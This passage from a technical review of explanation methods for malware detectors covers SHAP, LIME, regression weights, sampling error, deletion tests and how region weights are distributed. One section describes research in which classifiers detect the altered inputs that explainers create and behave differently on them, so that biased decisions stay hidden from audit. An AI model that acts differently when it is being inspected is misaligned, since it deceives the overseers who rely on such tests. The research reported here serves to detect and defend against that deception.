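The first lemma carries over in a stronger form. A file with half its regions zeroed is unlike almost any real program, even if the regions were independent to begin with. But byte-level changes avoid one problem of tabular SHAP, where replacing features directly can make them contradict one another. For example, the byte counts may describe a packed file while the entropy describes an unpacked one. Overwriting bytes produces an actual file, however strange, and the detector computes all its features from that file, so they are always consistent.

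### True to the model or true to the data

The main reply to Mohseni and colleagues predates their paper. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the properties of an object in the world from the inputs given to an algorithm. The inputs cause the output, and a person can set them to any values, including combinations that never occur in nature. The right experiment for finding out what an input does to the output is therefore to change it and leave the others alone. They conclude that SHAP's original justification was mistaken in using conditional values, and that the independent filling its software used as an approximation was in fact the correct method.

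Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, take a more moderate view, in which interventional values suit explaining a model and conditional values suit learning about the data. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and, for each applicant, set the highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when interventional values determined the ranking. In a second experiment, they simulated cancer patients' responses to a drug, which depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes, because they gave credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

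Region weights are true to the model in this sense. If overwriting a region lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.62, the detector does respond to that change, however unusual the altered file is. That information is useful to a developer looking for shortcuts or a tester looking for weaknesses. The criticism by Mohseni and colleagues still applies when an analyst wants to know which bytes make the program itself harmful. Conditional values would not answer that question either, because a feature can predict malware without doing any harm.

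The reply has a limit, because a detector's behaviour on unrealistic files may have little to do with its behaviour on ordinary ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this as a serious problem for interventional values, and treats the need to model how features are related as an equally serious problem for conditional values. People can also find an explanation clear when it rests on unrealistic inputs. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws each missing feature separately, which produces even less realistic combinations.

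*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows that a model's behaviour on other inputs can affect the explanation of a single prediction, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. In its example, a model uses one pair of features when a switch is on and another pair when it is off. When the switch is on, the second pair has no effect, but its Shapley values are generally not zero because the average includes cases in which the switch is missing.

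If a detector cannot parse a file without its header, the header may determine whether other regions affect the score. Suppose the detector scores a file 0.9 whenever the header is intact. Without the header, it falls back on byte statistics and scores the file 0.5 if a certain data region is present and 0.1 if not. The header's Shapley value is then 0.60 and the data region's is 0.20. Overwriting the data region has no effect on the score while the header is intact, so the 0.20 is accurate for the model but reflects only how it scores files with a damaged header.

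## Sampling error and the number of queries

Two runs of the same regression on the same file usually give different weights, even if the detector is deterministic, because each run draws its own random masks. A linear surrogate can't match the detector on every mask, so its weights depend partly on which masks the run draws. *OptiLIME* (2020), which proposes a variant of LIME, identifies this random sampling as the main source of LIME's instability.

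Sampling error comes from the part of the score that depends on combinations of regions. If the score were exactly a sum of separate contributions from the d regions, there would be no sampling error, because any d + 1 masks that separated the regions' effects would give the same weights.

### The standard error of a weight

Let the true weight of region i be the value that the regression would approach with unlimited queries, and let a mask's residual be the score minus the prediction of that ideal fit. With unlimited queries, the residuals average zero both among the masks that keep region i and among those that remove it. In a limited sample the two averages differ slightly, and the regression attributes the difference to region i. The error in the estimated weight is therefore roughly

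(average residual with region i kept) − (average residual with region i removed).

Suppose there are n queries, each keeping a region with probability p, and the residuals have standard deviation s. About np masks keep region i, so their average residual has a variance of s²/(np). The other average has a variance of s²/(n(1 − p)). The variance of the difference is the sum of the two, s²/(np(1 − p)), and its square root is the standard error:

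SE = s / √(n p(1 − p)).

At p = 1/2 this becomes 2s/√n. The derivation assumes that s is the same with and without the region, but at p = 1/2 the result holds for large n even if s differs.

In the three-region example, where A and B hold copies of a string and C holds a weak cue, the surrogate is wrong by 0.20 on every mask, so s = 0.2. Suppose the file also has 47 regions that the detector ignores, so there are too many masks to query them all. With 1,000 queries, the standard error is about 0.013. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true weight, so an investigator can't distinguish a weight below about 0.025 from zero. The copies of the string, at 0.40 each, are well above this threshold, and the cue, at 0.05, is about four standard errors from zero.

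The table shows how many queries it takes for a weight to equal two standard errors at p = 1/2. The last column uses s = 0.5, the worst case for a detector that returns only labels.

| Weight | Queries with s = 0.2 | Queries with s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 64 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 256 | 1,600 |
| 0.02 | 1,600 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 6,400 | 40,000 |

These numbers are minimums because, if the true weight is exactly two standard errors, about half of all runs will produce an estimate below the cutoff. With s = 0.2, detecting a weight of 0.01 with 80% probability takes about 12,500 queries.

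Halving a weight quadruples the number of queries needed to detect it, so small regions require many queries. Suppose d regions share evidence worth 0.80 equally and s stays at 0.2. Each region then has a weight of 0.80/d, which equals two standard errors after d² queries. That is 2,500 queries for 50 regions and 250,000 for 500.

Querying each mask together with its opposite, as Liu and colleagues do, can reduce the error without adding queries. In the example, the residual is −0.20 when a mask keeps both copies of the string or neither, and 0.20 when it keeps one, so a mask and its opposite always have the same residual. One of them keeps region i and the other removes it, so their residuals cancel in the estimate and the sampling error is zero. Interactions between two regions always cancel at p = 1/2, but interactions among three do not. The formula does not apply to paired masks because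 their residuals are not independent, but an investigator can measure the error directly by repeating the run.

The formula doesn't apply directly to Kernel SHAP either, because it weights masks by size. Sarpong and Commey note that Kernel SHAP's estimates from a sample of masks have some bias as well as variance.

### Hundreds of regions

With only d + 1 queries, there are as many unknowns as equations, so the surrogate can match every output exactly and still have weights that are far from the true ones. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − d − 1 instead of n avoids underestimating s. Replacing n with n − d in the standard error is also a reasonable correction, which for 500 regions increases the standard error by about 40% with 1,000 queries but only 5% with 5,000.

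Liu and colleagues prove that a near-optimal fit is possible with a number of queries that grows only slightly faster than the number of regions, and that this number can be reduced by at most a logarithmic factor. Their guarantee covers the total error across all weights, so any particular small weight may still be inaccurate.

Testing many weights at once also produces false findings. If a detector ignores all but a few of a file's 500 regions, about 23 of the ignored regions will still have estimates more than two standard errors from zero. With 10,000 queries and s = 0.2, the largest of these estimates would typically be about 0.013. To keep the chance of any false finding below 5%, the cutoff has to rise to about 3.9 standard errors. A weight of 0.01 then takes about 24,000 queries to reach the cutoff, instead of 6,400.

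The way an investigator draws the masks also affects how well the regression can estimate the weights. Removing long runs of neighbouring regions together makes their effects hard to separate. If two regions are in the same state, kept or removed, in 90% of masks, the standard error of each weight is 1.67 times as large as it would be if they were masked independently, and the same accuracy takes 2.8 times as many queries. The sum of the two weights remains accurate, so merging the regions may be better. If every mask keeps exactly half of the regions, the regression can't separate the constant from the weights, because the number of regions kept never varies.

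If only a few regions matter, sparse regression such as the lasso can find them with fewer queries than there are regions. The number it needs grows roughly with k log d, where d is the number of regions and k is the number that matter. A few hundred queries might therefore be enough to find five strong regions among 500, whereas ordinary least squares needs at least 501 to have a unique solution. But sparse regression does not make small weights easier to detect, and it works poorly if the evidence is spread thinly over the file. It also tends to select regions whose weights the noise has exaggerated, so it makes sense to re-estimate the selected weights with fresh queries.

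More queries also can't correct a flaw in the method. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compared LIME with two sparse regressions on four tabular datasets. Both regressions had lower errors with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000. On two of the datasets, LIME did no better with 100,000 samples than with 500. The paper attributes this to a constraint that its own methods enforce and LIME violates.

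### Detectors that return only labels

If the investigator codes malicious as 1 and benign as 0, a weight of 0.01 means keeping the region raises the share of malicious labels by one percentage point. The residual spread, s, can't exceed 0.5. It approaches that limit when about half of the labels are malicious and no single region predicts them well. Many files have a smaller spread. In the three-region example with a threshold of 0.5, s is 0.25.

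A worse case is a run in which every label is the same. Suppose ten regions each hold a copy of a string, and any one copy is enough for a malicious label. A coin-flip mask removes all ten with a probability of 1/1,024, so there is a 38% chance that 1,000 queries all return "malicious". Every estimated weight and every residual is then zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and the result looks perfectly precise.

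A simple rule gives a more realistic bound. If none of n queries returns a benign label, then with 95% confidence at most about 3/n of masks drawn the same way would return one. For 1,000 queries that is 0.3%, so no weight at p = 1/2 can exceed about 0.006. The zeros are therefore nearly correct for coin-flip masks, but they don't help an analyst locate the string.

Lowering p to 0.1 fixes this, because masks then remove all ten copies 35% of the time and each copy's weight rises to 0.39. With 1,000 queries the standard error is below 0.04, so all ten copies can be distinguished from noise. A detector that needs five regions together calls for a higher p, because only 3% of masks keep all five at p = 1/2, compared with 59% at p = 0.9.

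Moving p from 1/2 to 0.1 or 0.9 reduces p(1 − p) from 0.25 to 0.09, so an investigator needs 2.8 times as many queries if s stays the same. The extra queries are usually worthwhile if hardly any labels would change otherwise.

A small pilot, such as 20 queries at each of five values of p, shows where the labels start to vary. The highest value that produces a reasonable mix of labels is usually the best choice for a malicious file, because the altered copies stay closer to the original and contain less fill. The mix can be quite uneven, since Warnecke and colleagues found that 5% could be enough.

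If a feature-based model needs the header at a low p, the investigator can keep the header in every query, but cannot then estimate its weight. The other weights would describe only files with an intact header.

### Where LIME's coefficients settle

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, gave the first theoretical analysis of LIME. They proved that, for a linear model with numerical inputs, the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples n grows, with an error proportional to 1/√n, as in the standard-error formula. With enough samples, repeated runs will therefore give nearly the same coefficients, but those coefficients may still be misleading.

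In one of their examples, the model is f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, which ignores the other eight inputs. When the bandwidth, which is the width of LIME's proximity weighting, is 1, the coefficients of the two relevant inputs are about 11.4 and −4.1. When the bandwidth is 0.53, the second coefficient is zero, although the model depends on both inputs equally.

This happens because LIME divides the values of each numerical input into bins and records only whether an altered value falls in the same bin as the original. At certain bandwidths, the average value inside that bin equals the weighted average over all samples. Whether a value is in the bin then does not help predict whether it is high or low, so the coefficient is zero.

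*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) studies the software's default settings, under which the bandwidth does not affect the coefficients of a linear model but the number of bins does. In one experiment, increasing the number from four to five reduced every coefficient to nearly zero. For nonlinear models, changing the bandwidth can change a coefficient's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large bandwidth and as many samples as possible.

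A mask either keeps a file region or removes it, so there are no bins. The closest analysis is Garreau and Mardaoui's for images, whose superpixels work the same way. They too prove convergence, but the number of queries in their guarantee grows with d⁷ and with e^(4/ν²), where d is the number of superpixels and ν is the bandwidth. For 50 regions, the default bandwidth of 0.25 and an error of 0.01, that is more than 10^40 queries, leaving aside a constant factor. The guarantee covers the worst case, and they acknowledge that it is poor when there are many superpixels or the bandwidth is small. In their tests on a simple shape detector, 1,000 queries were enough for the coefficients to cluster around the predicted values.

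Garreau and Mardaoui also show that the bandwidth does not affect the limit if the model is linear. The same is true of a detector that adds up separate contributions from the regions. So if a region's weight changes with the bandwidth or with p by more than the sampling error, the region must interact with others.

Such an interaction can reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose a region holds a compressed archive, which raises the score by 0.3 if the rest of the file looks unfamiliar. If another region with the code of a well-known installer is present, the archive lowers the score by 0.1, because the file now looks like an ordinary setup program. The archive's weight is

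0.3(1 − p) − 0.1p = 0.3 − 0.4p.

The archive's average effect is 0.10 at p = 0.5, zero at p = 0.75 and −0.06 at p = 0.9. All three values are correct, but each is an average over a different set of masks. An investigator who fits the surrogate at two values of p would discover the interaction, but using only p = 0.75 would lead them to conclude that the archive was irrelevant.

A small bandwidth also wastes queries because the regression weights some masks much more heavily than others. Its effective sample size is roughly the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the version of LIME that Tan and colleagues analyse, with σ = 1 and coin-flip masks, 1,000 queries over 20 regions give an effective sample size of about 21. With 50 regions, even 10,000 queries give an effective sample size of less than one.

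In their experiments on 100 images, with a bandwidth of σ = 0.25 and more than 2,000 samples, LIME's 20 highest-ranked superpixels from different runs had an average overlap of only about 0.4, measured as the number in both lists divided by the number in either. LIME's surrogate also explained almost none of the variation in the model's output at that bandwidth. Methods that drew nearby samples directly gave stable results with 200 to 400 samples.

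More recent work confirms that the bandwidth matters for tabular data. Amoukou and Brunel used LIME to explain a random forest's predictions on a German credit dataset with two bandwidths, one twice the other. Switching between them reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients. Some of those coefficients may have been close to zero, where sampling error alone can change the sign. They don't report how many signs change when LIME runs twice with the same bandwidth.

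*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures a baseline, the "seed-noise floor", before comparing explanations. This floor is how much explanations vary when only the random seed changes, and it is measured for SHAP and for LIME with 5,000 perturbations and 12 features. Only differences above the floor are good evidence that a setting matters.

A better bandwidth may not be enough to fix LIME's error. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* tested a range of settings, from no proximity weighting to samples that changed about one input in seven. LIME's error was about 1.2 to 1.6 times that of the paper's methods at every setting.

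### What to report with a weight

A reader needs several other numbers to interpret a region's weight. The table lists them and shows which ones Sun and colleagues report in their 2022 preprint, the main study that fits region weights to detectors of Windows malware.

| Item | What it tells the reader | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of queries per fit, and p | How large the sampling error is and which average the weight estimates | Not stated |
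| Fit of the surrogate | How much of the score the weights leave unexplained | Not stated |
| Interval for each weight | Whether the weight differs from zero | Not stated |
| Fill | What the detector received in place of the region | Zeros |
| Region size | How precisely the weight locates the evidence | 4 to 8 KB |
| Agreement across seeds | Whether another run would give the same ranking | Not stated |

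A common measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate explains. It is about 0.67 in the three-region example. When R² is low, the weights predict the score on an individual mask poorly, though they can still be correct as averages. R² should be computed on queries that the regression did not use, especially if there are not many more queries than regions.

The interval covers only the randomness of the masks, not the bias from the fill. Repeating the fit with several seeds is a useful check on the interval because it also reveals errors in the formula's assumptions. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) turns such repetitions into a score. It estimates the distribution of each feature's attribution and treats the order of two features as stable only if their distributions overlap very little. *S-LIME* (2021) instead uses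 hypothesis tests during the run to decide how many perturbations a stable explanation requires.

The missing numbers make the small weights in the study by Sun and colleagues hard to interpret. About 43% of their MalConv weights were between 0 and 0.01, and if s was 0.2, it would take at least 6,400 queries to distinguish even the largest of these from zero. For the gradient-boosted model, they rank one region at −0.0277 above another at −0.0272. With the same s, it would take about 5 million queries to establish that order. s may have been much smaller for that file, since a single region received nearly all the weight, but we can't check this without a measure of fit. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved their method converges.

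Guo and colleagues report the number of altered copies and the surrogate's error, and Warnecke and colleagues report agreement between runs. Neither study covers region weights for Windows executables. Refitting the surrogate for a few of the original files with five different seeds would show which published weights are larger than the noise.

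## Testing an attribution against the detector

Repeating a fit shows whether the weights are stable, but stable weights can still misrepresent the detector. To check them, an investigator has to change the file again and compare the detector's output with the output the weights predict.

### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity is how well an attribution predicts what the detector does when regions change. For a surrogate g, a common measure is the average of

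(f(h(z)) − g(z))²

over a set of masks z, where a smaller average means higher fidelity. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), describes fidelity as how accurately the surrogate mimics the original model near the input in question.

Plausibility is how reasonable an attribution looks to an analyst. Suppose a detector flags a ransomware program only because of a header value that one compiler always writes. An attribution that highlights the header value is correct and would alert the developer to this shortcut, but it looks like a mistake. One that highlights the encryption routine looks right but has low fidelity. Mohseni and colleagues observe that people now often treat SHAP values as evidence that a classifier has learned the right thing. A plausible attribution supports that conclusion only if it also has high fidelity.

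### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes regions in order of weight, highest first, and records the score after each removal. If the attribution is good, the score falls quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank file and restores the regions in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. *EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026), which presents a system that decides which malware verdicts need an analyst's review, calls for such tests before anyone relies on explanations.

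In the three-region example, A and B hold copies of a string worth 0.80, and C holds a cue worth 0.05. Regression ranks A and B first, whereas occlusion ranks C first. The table shows the scores after each step.

| Order of regions | After removing 1, 2 and 3 | After restoring 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression: A, B, C | 0.95, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Occlusion effects: C, A, B | 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.95, 0.95 |
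| Average over random orders | 0.93, 0.65, 0.10 | 0.65, 0.93, 0.95 |

A deletion test that stopped after one region would favour the occlusion ranking. Over all three steps, the average score (lower is better) is 0.40 for the regression ranking, 0.63 for the occlusion ranking and 0.56 for a random order. The occlusion ranking therefore does worse than a random order, although every effect in it is correct.

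Removing regions in random order is an essential baseline because removing almost any part of a file can change the score. The random removals should cover about as many bytes as those guided by the attribution, because otherwise a method could pass by choosing large regions.

### New masks and other methods

A deletion test checks only the order of the regions. An investigator can check the size of the weights by comparing the surrogate's predictions with the detector's scores on masks not used in the fit.

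The result depends on how many regions the new masks remove. In the example, the surrogate explains about two-thirds of the variation in scores when masks keep each region with probability 0.5. At a probability of 0.9, the surrogate is still wrong by 0.20 on every mask, but the scores hardly vary because at least one copy of the string is present 99% of the time. The surrogate's squared error is then about six times the variance of the scores, so predicting the average score every time would be much more accurate. Anyone reporting high fidelity therefore needs to state how they drew the test masks.

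Another common check is whether different methods agree. In *The Road Less Traveled*, Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025) compared three kinds of heatmap by eye for a network that classifies malware images. For one malware family, a gradient-based heatmap highlighted the top and bottom of the image, but masking one area at a time revealed no clear area of interest. For another family, none of the methods showed a consistent pattern, although the network classified it reasonably well.

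Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. The regression weights and occlusion effects in the table, for example, disagree because they measure different things. Methods that use the same fill can also share the same bias, so their agreement doesn't establish that their attributions are faithful to the detector.

### When the test repeats the attribution

If an investigator fills regions with zeros both to compute the weights and to test them, the weights will pass partly because the test reuses the method that produced them. With occlusion effects, the first step of the deletion test repeats an earlier query, and filling any other single region could not lower the score further. Regression weights and Shapley values average many similar changes, so the overlap between computing and testing them is less direct.

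If a deletion test uses the same fill as the attribution, missingness bias, the detector's reaction to the fill itself, will appear in both. For example, if overwriting an irrelevant region with zeros lowers the score by 0.3, a deletion test with zeros will show the same drop, but one with random bytes may show none.

As the table shows, a test with the same fill can still reveal sampling error, a poor surrogate or interactions between regions, but it cannot establish that the weights hold for other kinds of change.

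The simplest improvement is to fit the weights using zeros as the fill, then test them using random or benign bytes. If the ranking still beats a random one, it is unlikely to be mainly a result of the zeros. If it does not, the weights depend on the fill, but the investigator still cannot tell which fill is better.

An investigator can also test the choice of region boundaries by shifting the grid half a region and refitting. The weight of a short string should reappear in one of the two new regions that overlap the old one. If neither gets much weight, the old boundary may have split something the detector processes as a unit.

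Retraining a model on masked files avoids testing it on inputs unlike its training data. *Through the Static* (Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti, 2025) masked the parts of malware images that heatmaps marked as unimportant, then trained new classifiers on the masked images. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 2–8%. This suggests that the remaining parts held enough information to tell malware families apart. The result is weaker evidence that the original networks used those parts, because the new classifiers were different models.

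### The 2019 comparison of methods for security

Warnecke and colleagues proposed six criteria for explanations in security and used them to compare six explanation methods on four neural networks. Three of the methods need access to the network: plain gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network one layer at a time. The other three were LIME, SHAP and LEMNA.

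| Criterion | Requirement | Example of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | Removing top-ranked features lowers the score | Average score left: 0.431 for integrated gradients, 0.582 for LIME, 0.823 for SHAP |
| Sparsity | Only a few features get large values | On one Android app, LRP marked 14 instructions and LEMNA 2,048 |
| Completeness | Every input gets a usable explanation | SHAP gave every feature of one benign app a value of zero |
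| Stability | Repeated runs agree | Only the three methods with access to the network always agreed |
| Efficiency | Explanations don't delay an analyst's work | LEMNA took about an hour on the largest app |
| Robustness | An attacker cannot separate the explanation from the verdict | No method met this requirement |

Integrated gradients and LRP did best overall. Circularity doesn't explain their lead in the deletion test. On two of the four systems, the deletion test zeroed features, as LIME and SHAP did when computing their explanations. That should have helped LIME and SHAP, but LRP, which doesn't mask any features, still did better than they did on both systems.

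The published results don't include a random ranking, which makes the weak results hard to interpret. For an Android detector that reads program instructions, removing SHAP's top-ranked instructions left 97% of the detector's score on average. Removing randomly chosen instructions might have lowered the score just as much.

Warnecke and colleagues also tried a workaround for people without access to the network, training substitute networks on a detector's outputs and applying LRP to the substitutes. On average, about 70% of the top ten features matched those for the original network on one Android detector, and about 55% on the PDF detector. The approach assumes unlimited queries, and a substitute can give the same verdicts based on different features.

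### Testing heatmaps on named file sections

A more recent deletion test comes from De Jonge's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications*. De Jonge trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 10,010 files whose bytes were displayed as grey pixels. The files were split equally among 14 classes: twelve types of malware, benign Windows programs and benign Linux programs. The malware samples had been disabled but kept their signatures.

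De Jonge produced heatmaps with LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to find the image areas that most support a class. De Jonge then mapped the heatmaps to named file sections and averaged each section's score within each class. For the deletion test, De Jonge blacked out the highest-ranked sections for each class.

The classifier's accuracy was 99.93% on unaltered files. Zeroing the section that SHAP ranked highest reduced it to 62.92%, and zeroing Grad-CAM's top section reduced it to 76.96%. With the top three sections zeroed, accuracy was below 50% for every attribution method. Filling the sections with random noise instead of zeros gave similar results.

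The random baseline makes the drop less dramatic. De Jonge averaged five runs with randomly ranked sections and reports that the baseline was roughly 8% above 64.3% after three removals, or about 70–72%. Removing any three sections therefore accounts for nearly 30 percentage points of the drop, and choosing them by heatmap accounts for at least another 20. De Jonge found only a very weak correlation between a section's size and its heatmap score, so size probably doesn't explain the difference, though the top three sections may still have been larger than three random ones.

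Removing the lowest-ranked sections was a harder test. Accuracy stayed above 99.8% for every method after the bottom two were removed, but removing Grad-CAM's bottom three reduced it to 64.3%, below the random baseline. SHAP did much better, with accuracy at 85.7% after its bottom five were removed.

This test is less circular than the one from 2019. SHAP filled masked areas by extending the surrounding pixels, and Grad-CAM did not mask anything, so neither method used the zeros or noise that the deletion test used. LIME was the best black-box method in 2019 and SHAP the worst on average, but SHAP did better than LIME in the thesis. An investigator therefore can't assume that the best method for one detector will be the best for another.

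The heatmaps cannot locate small sections precisely. Resizing every image to 224 rows makes each row cover about 4,700 bytes of a 1 MiB file. Grad-CAM is coarser because the ResNet-18 layer it uses has only seven rows, each covering about 150 KB of such a file. De Jonge also averaged the heatmap across each row, so small sections that shared a row received the same score. This may be why two small Linux sections, .init_array and .fini_array, have identical average scores under all three methods.

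The thesis shows that the highlighted sections help to identify a file's class, but its results have limited bearing on a malicious-or-benign verdict. Many of the classifier's errors might leave that verdict unchanged, because mistaking one type of malware for another lowers accuracy but still labels the file malicious. A classifier that had lost all its evidence and chose among the 14 classes at random would call a file malicious 12 times out of 14.

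### Tests on raw-byte detectors

Recent tests on networks that classify raw bytes as malicious or benign are less systematic. Perasso and colleagues computed integrated gradients on 420 files for two networks, one of them MalConv. They subtracted the share of attribution on three areas that should be irrelevant from the share on the code, and the difference was positive for both networks. This test measures plausibility, which is whether the attribution matches what an expert would expect. They did not report a deletion test to check whether the attribution described the networks correctly.

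*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* checks an attribution for MalConv more directly. A gradient method assigned 86% of the attribution to the body of the file and 0.8% to the DOS header. Consistent with this, an attack that altered the DOS header evaded detection for only 0.1% of 1,000 malicious files.

The first 4 KB alone separated malicious from benign files as well as the whole file did, with an AUC of 0.999997, although the attribution might suggest that a classifier needs the rest of the file. Both results can hold if the evidence is redundant, because a detector can then use the body when it is present and still classify files without it. The first 4 KB includes the DOS header, the PE headers and often some code.

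The paper does not state whether the same trained network scored the shortened files or whether a new network was trained on them. If a new one was, the result shows what information the first 4 KB contains, but not how the original network used it. To show whether that region is sufficient for the verdict, necessary, or both, the original network would have to score the first 4 KB alone and the file without it.

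### Detectors that behave differently when tested

All these tests assume that a detector treats altered files the same way as ordinary ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a model's owner can break this assumption. They built classifiers that used race or gender to make decisions about real people but switched to a harmless feature when an input looked like one of the altered copies that LIME or SHAP creates.

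LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every test case on two datasets and for 91% on a third. With SHAP, the deception displaced the sensitive feature from first place in 84–100% of cases when there was one harmless feature, and less often when there were two. The disguised classifiers that deceived LIME matched every original decision. Those that deceived SHAP matched only 75–91% of the original decisions on ordinary test cases, and a malware detector that changed that many verdicts would be of little use.

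The attack works only if the model can recognise altered inputs. LIME became very vulnerable once the model's classifier for altered inputs had an F1 score above about 0.8, while SHAP's explanations worsened more gradually, starting at about 0.45. These experiments used tables of personal data, but a program with half its regions zeroed should also be easy to recognise. A detector could even switch behaviour by accident, for instance when a missing header prevents it from parsing the file.

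Deletion tests and new masks would not reveal the deception if they altered files in the same way as the attribution method. The detector would respond to the altered files as the attribution predicted, so measured fidelity could be high even if the attribution did not explain verdicts on ordinary files. A better check is to compare the attribution with the detector's verdicts on real versions of the same program that differ in the region of interest.

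In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tried to make the explanations harder to fool. They reproduced the earlier results on one of the datasets, then multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The combined explanation stayed reliable until the F1 score for recognising altered inputs reached about 0.75, then gradually worsened.

This is weak evidence that multiplying LIME and SHAP values is a remedy. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not fair, because they tested the combination only against models designed to fool LIME or SHAP separately. Multiplication also loses information that matters for malware. If LIME and SHAP both give a region a negative value, meaning that it pushes the verdict towards benign, the product is positive and the region appears to push the verdict towards malicious.

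## How influence is spread across a file

A verdict may depend on a single region, on a handful, or on small contributions from hundreds. An analyst deciding where to start reading needs to know which, and so does a developer judging how easily the verdict could change. Finding out requires comparing all the weights in the file.

### The published weights

Sun and colleagues (2023) published the main figures for detectors of Windows malware. They cut a sample of files into regions of 4 to 8 KB, estimated each region's weight by least squares and sorted the weights into four ranges.

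| Weight | MalConv | AvastNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 43.2% | 44.2% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| 0.2 to 1 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The paper concludes that most of a file has little influence and that fewer than 1% of regions have a large effect, which is a fair reading of the table. It also concludes that the weights follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of about zero.

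The mean weight would be close to zero for almost any detector. The surrogate has no constant term, so a file's weights add up to roughly its score. If a file scores 0.9 and has 100 regions, the mean weight is about 0.009, whether one region holds all the influence or every region holds the same amount.

### Testing the normal curve

The table has no range for negative weights, although Sun and colleagues describe a region that pushes MalConv towards a benign verdict. The percentages add up to 100, so the ranges probably contain absolute values. If they left out the negative weights instead, the test below would still work, because a normal curve centred on zero is symmetric.

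Such a curve has only one adjustable number, its standard deviation, so one percentage from the table is enough to set it and the others can be used to check the fit. For 43.2% of MalConv's weights to lie within 0.01 of zero, the standard deviation must be about 0.0175. A weight of 0.1 is then 5.7 standard deviations from zero, and only about one weight in 100 million should be larger, whereas 6% are in the table.

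Fitting the normal curve so that 94% of weights fall below 0.1 doesn't work either. The standard deviation rises to 0.053, which leaves too few weights near zero and too few above 0.2. The table below compares both normal curves with two alternatives. Under an exponential curve, doubling the threshold squares the share of regions above it, so 6% above 0.1 implies 0.36% above 0.2. A stretched exponential declines more slowly at large values and has a second adjustable number, so it can match the data at both 0.01 and 0.1.

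| Curve | Below 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights, MalConv | 43.2% | 50.8% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Normal, matched at 0.01 | 43.2% | 56.8% | 0.000001% | 0% |
| Normal, matched at 0.1 | 15% | 79% | 6.0% | 0.02% |
| Exponential, matched at 0.1 | 24% | 70% | 5.6% | 0.36% |
| Stretched exponential, matched at both | 43.2% | 50.8% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

The weights are heavy-tailed in the loose sense that most are tiny and large ones are far more common than in a normal distribution.

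Strictly, a heavy tail eventually declines more slowly than any exponential curve. Four ranges can't establish that, and the published share above 0.2 lies between the predictions of the exponential, which is not heavy-tailed, and the stretched exponential, which is. The definition also concerns arbitrarily large values, but a weight estimated from scores between 0 and 1 has an upper limit.

*Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) develops tests for power laws in data available only as counts in ranges. A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the share of values above x is proportional to a fixed negative power of x. The paper warns that samples from other distributions, including the log-normal and the stretched exponential, can look like a power law on a graph. Its test compares the fitted curve with synthetic samples of the same size, so it requires the number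 of weights in each range, but Sun and colleagues give only percentages.

The shape of the tail determines how often a single region could decide a verdict. About one region in 1.3 million has a weight above 0.5 under the exponential curve, compared with about one in 5,300 under a power law that matches the published shares above 0.1 and 0.2. If every file had 100 regions, about one file in 13,000 would contain such a region under the exponential curve, and about one in 53 under the power law.

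The table also doesn't show how much of the total influence comes from the heavier regions. The 6% of weights above 0.1 account for 76% of the sum of absolute weights if they all lie at the top of their ranges and the rest lie at the bottom, but only 11% if the positions are reversed.

### Other explanations for the shape

The table combines regions from different files, which alone could produce a long tail. A small file's score is divided among few regions, so each region tends to have a larger weight. The following invented collection of 88 files shows how large this effect can be. Every file scores 0.9, and all regions within a file have the same weight.

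| Number of files | Regions per file | Weight of each region | Share of all regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 200 | 0.0045 | 41.6% |
| 44 | 40 | 0.0225 | 52.3% |
| 31 | 6 | 0.15 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.5% |

These shares almost match the published ones, even though influence is spread evenly within every file. Real weights are not this even, and some are negative, but the example shows that readers can't tell from a combined table whether a file has a few dominant regions or the collection has a few small files. Large files also count for more in a combined table. The seven largest files in the example supply 42% of the regions, while the 37 smallest supply 6%.

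The percentages also depend on region size. Suppose a detector responds to one short string in an 800 KB file. One region in 100 has a large weight if regions are 8 KB, but only one in 200 does if they are 4 KB, even though the file and the detector are the same. If the evidence is spread evenly instead, halving the region size halves each weight, which could move a weight of 0.015 into the lowest range.

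Sampling error probably affects the two lowest ranges most. With 1,000 coin-flip masks and residuals of about 0.2, the standard error of a weight is about 0.013. If every region had a true weight of zero, about 57% of the estimates would fall below 0.01 and 43% between 0.01 and 0.1. The published split between these two ranges may therefore reveal little about the detectors.

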